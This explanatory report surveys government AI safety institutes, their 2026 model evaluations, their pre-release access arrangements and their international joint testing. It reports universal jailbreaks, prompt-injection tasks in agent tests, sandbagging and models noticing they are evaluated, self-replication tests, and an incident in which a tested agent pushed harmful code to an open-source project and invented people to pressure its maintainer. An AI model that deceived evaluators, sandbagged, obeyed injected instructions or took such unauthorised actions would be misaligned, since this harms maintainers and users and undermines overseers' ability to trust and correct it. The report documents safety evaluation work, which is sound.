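AISI also ran experiments with people, because a model that knows more than an expert may still not be useful to a beginner. It asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people using frontier models as for people with only the internet. The 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the models almost certainly helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Writing workable instructions is easier than carrying them out.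 AISI said that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it did not publish figures.

Some of the findings soon became outdated. In the *Trends Report*, AISI said that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks, but in April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

In a study of political persuasion published in *Science*, AISI had people discuss political issues with different models and measured how their attitudes changed compared with a control group. The researchers gave open models of different sizes the same final training to isolate the effect of size. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect and allowed smaller models to rival larger ones. Methods that made models more persuasive often made them less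 accurate. The most effective technique, telling the model to fill the conversation with facts, also led to more false claims.

AISI's research on everyday use was more reassuring. In its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In separate experiments, looking up political issues with AI improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet. These results are compatible with the findings on persuasion, because most people who look something up are not using a model trained or told to persuade them.

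AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The two figures come from different kinds of test, described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and are not the ends of a statistical interval. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, with ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

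AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. A model may stall in a range because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going, and the results do not show which. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so they provide the least evidence about the skills that would most worry a government.

The gap matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. By December 2026 the gap had "broadly held", according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but open models had become much more capable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new ranges, the model matched a closed model from June.

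GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's Zero Energy range. This gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 100% for its success rate, so the model was reliable in this setting. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

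A configuration error made the test easier than AISI had intended. The models started with more access to internal systems than the design allowed, like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network, although they still had no login details. There was also no security team watching for intruders, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks. The result is strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a well-defended network from a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that they could break in from outside or avoid being caught. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately.

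### The US centre's tests

In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Both models are now far less capable than the best current models.

The US centre has since evaluated several Chinese models. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after its release and shortly before the company planned to publish the model's weights. Part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real software flaws, to measure how far a model could get in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of control over the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

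Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 would be weak evidence by itself, because 41 tasks leave a wide margin of error. But Kimi K3 also did better on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts.

CAISI tested the US models with some of their safeguards off, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore measures the models' abilities, not what an ordinary user could do with them. A weaker model that helps with attacks may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

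CAISI also combines results from several tests into a single cyber score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's score was less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell short on accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Findings about cost depend heavily on the models and tasks compared. AISI calculated that short cyber tasks that both models always solved cost $0.28 per task with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5.

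In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a chemistry test, under a partnership with the centre, by then called CAISSI. Experts compiled its 600 questions, which cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

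The models' judgement was more worrying than their knowledge. They often rated the danger of a question differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they recognised that the information might be misused. Contrary to what Scale had expected, they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. DualChem does not show how much the answers would help someone in a laboratory. Measuring that would take an experiment with people.

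Scale keeps the DualChem data private because a model that has seen the questions in training may do well without having the skill. In July 2026, NIST announced a similar approach for its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Private data makes a score more trustworthy, but it makes mistakes in the questions harder for outsiders to find.

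### What tests cannot show

A failed test does not prove that a model lacks a capability. Even if a model fails ten times out of ten, the 95% interval for its success rate extends to about 28%. More attempts would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still apply only to that model with the same tools and time limit. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, might have solved it with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

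AISI thinks its tests may generally underestimate what models can do. It often cannot give a model further training for a task, does not use as much computing power as it could, and does not always build a special scaffold. An attacker with more money or patience might get more out of the same model. A model's failure at a task is more reassuring when it also fails at much easier versions, because a better scaffold is then less likely to make it succeed.

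A test can also overstate what a model could do in the real world. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that completes it might be caught early in a real attack. AISI's self-replication tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do outside the test, where it would also need to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. In 2025 the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running. A developer can also update a model after the test, so the public may use a different version from the one tested.

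The hardest limit to overcome is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than usual or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to. To check whether they had done so unprompted, it used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no case of a model writing that it intended to underperform, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

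That search could find only intentions that a model had written down. AISI has also used deception probes to look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, but both they and the monitors were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. This evidence all comes from 2025 or earlier, so it offers limited reassurance about the much more capable models of late 2026.

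### Whether testing changes safeguards

Developers sometimes fix flaws that the institutes find. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day.

AISI's testing may have influenced the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but this case is less certain. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The order of events fits that explanation, but OpenAI had also rated the model's cyber abilities at the highest level of its own risk scale, so it might have added the same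 protections without AISI.

AISI's jailbreak tests show that at least some safeguards have improved. AISI tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests for help with biological misuse. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in 10 minutes for the first system and in more than seven hours for the second. AISI attributes such progress to companies' extra layers of protection and their efforts to find and fix jailbreaks. The institute's own tests are part of that effort, but the comparison does not show how much they contributed.

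Companies can make the benefit last by turning old findings into permanent tests. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks that earlier testing uncovered. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training methods and to testing by its own staff and outsiders, so the figures do not show how much any government institute contributed.

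The improvement has also been uneven. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and simple, widely known attacks still worked on some recent models. A model's resistance depended most on how much work its developer had put into defences, and more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak.

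## How institutes get access to models without legal power

UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI chose to share it, though no British law required the company to do so. Pre-deployment access, meaning access for outside testers before a model's release, can come from a company's goodwill, a written agreement, or a law that lets officials demand the model.

| Basis of access | What the company owes | What can follow a refusal | Example |
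|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Nothing specific | Testers wait for the public version | Companies' support for outside testing at the Bletchley summit |
| Written agreement | Access on stated terms, usually without legal force | Testers complain or end the cooperation | The US institute's agreements with five developers |
| Legal power | Whatever the law requires | A regulator imposes a fine or restricts the model | The EU AI Office's powers under the EU AI Act |

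These categories overlap, because an agreement that no court will enforce still depends on goodwill. Britain has gained wide access on voluntary terms. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in August 2026 that UK AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that the United States was the only other country with such access.

### What an access agreement covers

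Most of these agreements are memoranda of understanding, which set out cooperation and usually create no enforceable duty. The detailed terms are often private, but public descriptions show what the two sides have to settle:

- Models: OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the US institute access to "major new models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such wording leaves room for argument about whether an update counts.
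- Timing: The same agreements covered access both before and after release. A model that arrives a few days before its launch leaves little time for long tests, or for fixing what they reveal.
- Depth: Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, as Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported. They also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful requests.
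- Confidentiality: Developers want to protect trade secrets and prevent theft of the model, so they need to know who in government will see it and how officials will secure it.
- Publication: The two sides must decide who may publish results and whether the company can remove anything first. The 2024 US agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

If a company stops complying, the institute can protest privately, tell the public, or test the version that customers receive. That version normally has its safeguards on, which makes it harder to measure what the model can do without them. The institute also loses its chance to influence the safeguards before launch. It has no contract to enforce in court, and the company could respond to a public protest by denying it access to the next model.

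### The US agreements

The US AISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under President Biden, and the deals outlasted his administration. On 5 May 2026 the institute, since renamed CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, it had already renegotiated the earlier deals to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as "ongoing" and said they reflected updated memoranda. NIST's announcement did not specify which terms had changed.

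The 2024 agreements covered only two of the frontier developers. The new signatories filled much of that gap, though Meta was not among the companies NIST named.

These companies may have had motives besides goodwill. A day before the announcement, the press reported that the White House was considering an order on cybersecurity that might include government clearance of new models. Agreements like these take time to negotiate, so the reports probably did not prompt them, but developers may have already known that officials wanted more oversight.

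### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed that order four weeks later, on 2 June. He had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it would stifle innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference, which was that the final order cut the government's early access from 90 days to up to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

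The text in the Federal Register sets out a process with four steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, which measures a model's cyber abilities and sets the threshold for calling it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
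3. If the model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They receive the model early so that they can, among other things, strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end at the release to partners, and the general public may wait longer. The order also directs agencies to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and to guard against theft by insiders.

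The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role through NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify, though CAISI's own agreements can still cover it.

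The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance requirement. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues found no penalty for companies that stay out, but said they might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warned that a major developer could decline to take part, leaving a gap in the government's coverage.

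By July there were already doubts about how voluntary the system was. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing which organisations could use their restricted cybersecurity models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the companies' lists of users. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

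White House officials finished their voluntary AI testing framework by their 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House did not release the framework itself, although it is unclassified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also did not disclose when companies would begin to use it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

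In early September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the secret AI review framework. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that this favoured the biggest companies. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies also faced a lawsuit alleging that the secrecy could hide corruption.

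Keeping test questions secret makes a test harder to game, but that does not justify hiding basic procedure, such as who may take part and how long officials keep a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the further objection that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The research centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. An extra check would take time, which matters when the review lasts 30 days at most.

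### The dispute over British access

In June 2026, the Trump administration blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for a British exemption. A source told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government wider early access. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, said it was unclear whether Britain would have access to advanced AI, and on what terms.

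UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5 despite the restrictions. But on 1 September, Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch. Comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left out the British testers, and British officials feared that US companies were becoming protectionist.

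The British government was conciliatory in public. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. The spokesperson noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan,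 2026).

A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for "every new frontier model" because "they're American companies". The security argument has some force, since a new model may find flaws in software that US agencies use, and the agencies would like to fix them before more people have the model. But a test by an allied institute would endanger those systems only if the model or the findings leaked. The claim about a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless US officials had reviewed that model first.

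Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had written that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had withheld within a month. OpenAI's actions are less clear.

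On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. It is unclear why the administration changed its mind, as representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

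Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, because Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by 11 October and officials may have made their request well before Politico learned of it.

Access resumed in practice, and UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. But Britain gained no right to see the models. The White House only stopped objecting to companies sharing them, and it could object again.

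### The EU AI Office's legal powers

Unlike institutes that rely on developers' permission, the EU AI Office can, under the EU AI Act, require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. It can also evaluate the model if these are not enough to establish whether the provider is complying, or to investigate serious risks at EU level. For an evaluation, it can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work.

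A provider that refuses to give the EU AI Office access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission, of which the office is part, can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

Providers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. The Act had been law since August 2024, and the EU has phased in its provisions, although Sandle's report describes the Act as coming into force on 2 August 2026. The Commission had held these powers for four months by December 2026, and the office does not appear to have publicly used them to demand a model.

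The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation, The Next Web reported, but it still did not have Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had already tested Mythos 5 on a voluntary basis. ENISA doesn't hold the AI Office's powers, so the case didn't test them, but it does show that the EU's strict law did not automatically give its own experts early access.

The Act also does not create a general right to test models before release. Its duties apply to providers that place models on the EU market, so they probably do not cover a model that only US organisations can use.

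### Should institutes have a legal right to access?

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew a stronger conclusion. He wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. The case for such a law depends on four claims:

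1. Testing before release prevents harm that later testing would not.
2. Voluntary access can fail.
3. A law would secure access.
4. The benefits would exceed the costs.

The case for testing before release is that developers can still change a model's safeguards. Ticong reports that findings from government evaluations influenced Anthropic's defences. Sceptics can reply that later testing also reveals a lot. In August, when Mythos 5 was already in restricted use, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project, then invented people who urged the project's maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off cyber safeguards, so the conditions differed from ordinary use.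 Early testing matters most for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, because they cannot undo the release.

The events of September 2026 showed that voluntary access can fail, though not that it will fail often. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, expects more trouble because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". However, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same month that it missed Mythos 5.1, and it regained access within weeks.

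The third claim is the weakest in Britain's case, because the main obstacle was a foreign government. Parliament could ban companies from offering an untested model in Britain. If the White House then asked a US developer not to share that model, the company would have to defy one of the two governments. It would probably side with the United States, which can block exports and is probably a more important customer. The company could also release the model elsewhere and make British users wait. Such a ban would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to US organisations.

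A British law would have more effect on a developer with many staff and assets in the country, such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London. A US law would have a wider effect because most leading Western developers are American. The Congressional Research Service presents mandatory testing before release as an option for Congress and cites a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require it for certain models.

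An institute with an enforceable right to access might still get worse access than a willing company would give it. A law could require companies to supply internal security information and engineers who can explain how a system works, but officials would struggle to prove that a company was being slow or unhelpful on purpose.

The most obvious drawback is delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and had an improved version ready for testing by 10 November. If British customers had to wait 30 days for each model, they would lack it for much of its time at the frontier. Those customers include security teams that want the best models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Developers might also invest less in Britain, which hopes to attract AI companies. The government could reduce the delay by running its tests alongside the US review, or by giving testers a right to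 see a model but not to delay its release.

A reserve power would burden developers less than a general requirement to submit every model. Ministers could use it only when a company refused voluntary access, so cooperative developers would carry on as they do now. It would help when a company simply did not want outside scrutiny, but would do little about another request from the White House, which Britain would still need to handle through diplomacy. The case for this narrow law is therefore stronger than the case for making every release depend on a British test, but even the narrow law would not have prevented the dispute of autumn 2026.

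### The British government's position

The British government has not ruled out legislation. Narayan told Sandle in August that the government would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing was no longer enough to protect the public. He said he was concerned with outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism".

His tone was firmer after the dispute. He prepared a speech for 12 October warning that developers must improve their security and that governments cannot leave them to regulate themselves, Butcher reported. The planned measures were more limited. Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, must report security breaches involving AI, but would not give UK AISI a right to see a developer's model. In mid-November the institute still had no legal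 power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that changing this would take new legislation.

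## How institutes work together across borders

In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. The British and American institutes both belonged to the International Network at the time, but membership did not entitle Britain to access the models. The network is an association of technical bodies with no underlying treaty and no budget of its own, and it cannot tell its members what to test or share. Joint work depends on members volunteering staff and computing time.

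### Members and name

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations.

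The ten members are still Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through its AI Office. India has an institute but is not a member, and neither is China. Germany has no membership separate from the EU's.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes.

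### The joint tests

Members published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. They mainly wanted to learn how to test models together, so they were less interested in the scores than in why the scores differed.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading institutes | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and UK | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (cyber) |
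| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks; separate cyber tests | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking puzzles |

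### Why the same test gave different scores

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's initial score was 89.9%, while the American score was 96.4%, with a margin of error of half a point, so chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

The teams compared their code and read one another's logs. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the corrections, although the model itself had not improved.

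In the reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. Some questions had no answer in the text, which tested whether the model would invent one. The scores below are F1 scores, which balance how much of a model's answer is right against how much of the right answer it includes.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |
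| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning but no examples | 82.7 |

The model has no single correct score, because its results depend on the instructions it is given. The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions, so its result was closer to the best the model could do. The British result was closer to what a user might get from a simple request. If the two institutes had tested different models, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the instructions for a difference in ability.

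The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators always grade models by the same criteria. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to know. The same prompt can put one model at a disadvantage, so evaluators who want to find the most each model can do may need a different prompt for each.

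### Translation and grading

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and experts in each language checked the grades.

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

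The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Errors this frequent could hide or exaggerate the gap between English and another language. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The grader accepted the model's reply because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

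Even an accurate translation can change what a prompt tests. Canada's team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, found that a question about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a copyright test because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) makes the same point about more serious dangers, noting that an answer may pose little risk in one country and a large one in another, depending on local rules and infrastructure. Testers therefore have to choose between preserving the wording and preserving the meaning, and either choice limits how well they can compare results.

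The exercise also had a cyber part, in which Britain gave Mistral Large one public set of hacking tasks and a larger set from France. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time members agreed on their prompts before starting, which saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

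### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents working with tools such as email or a command line. Nine members took part. The United States was not among them, although the cyber part used test software that CAISI had written.

The tests for fraud and data leaks gave the agents three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In the rest, the request was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one included a password. The tools were simulated, so nobody was harmed if an agent did the wrong thing.

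In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported that human graders passed the larger model on about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one on about 23%. These rates were lower than in the earlier exercise, which suggests that safeguards built for conversation may protect less well when a model can act. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

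A pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it refused or because it could not work the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures of the second kind. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team thought this was because the models were worse at carrying out the instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

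Automated grading was even less reliable for agents than for conversation. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. In one task, the agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classed the request as harmless. People could not always agree on cases either, such as whether an agent should send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

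In the cyber part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two sets of hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. The models succeeded in 56–68% of attempts on the easier set, but only 8–11% on the harder one. Doubling the number of tokens a model could use made almost no difference.

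Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, cut one model's average score on the easier puzzles by about 39%. The other model was much less sensitive. Two institutes that used different temperatures could therefore disagree about which model was better. Even with identical settings, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the easier puzzles.

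Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models might have failed some of those attempts anyway. But such faults tend to make a model look less capable than it is, and for a government assessing risk, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

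The scores are out of date, as the Zero Energy results show, but the advice on method has lasted better. The participants recommended trying different settings on a few tasks before a full test, setting the token limit high enough that more tokens would not help, and reading the records to check that every task can be solved.

### The network's work in 2026

In February 2026, shortly before the summit in India, the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions. NIST published the same list in the United States in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the country's absence from the third exercise did not mean that it had left the network.

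The members met again in Seoul in July, alongside a major machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance document, which is for private evaluators. In it, they advise evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, check whether a model may have seen the questions in training, and compare a sample of automated grades with human judgements.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly with multiple-choice or open-ended questions. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, experiments on how much a model helps people, and how to interpret results. It would help a company choose a model for customer service, but contains little about tests like Zero Energy. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

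Three institutes also published their own papers. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product, since the model is only one part of what people use. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. France's institute advised testers with little money to first ask what decision their results could change, and to run cheap tests before expensive ones.

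### Who should belong, and for what purpose

Trust is easier to maintain in a small network. Institutes that see unreleased models have to protect companies' secrets, and each new member could leak them. The institutes also differ greatly in resources. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes UK AISI as the only well-resourced institute.

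But membership in the network does not really bring privileged access. None of the reports on its three exercises describes a test of an unreleased model, and the first used public questions and an open model. Members arrange more sensitive cooperation directly with each other. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, they agreed to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

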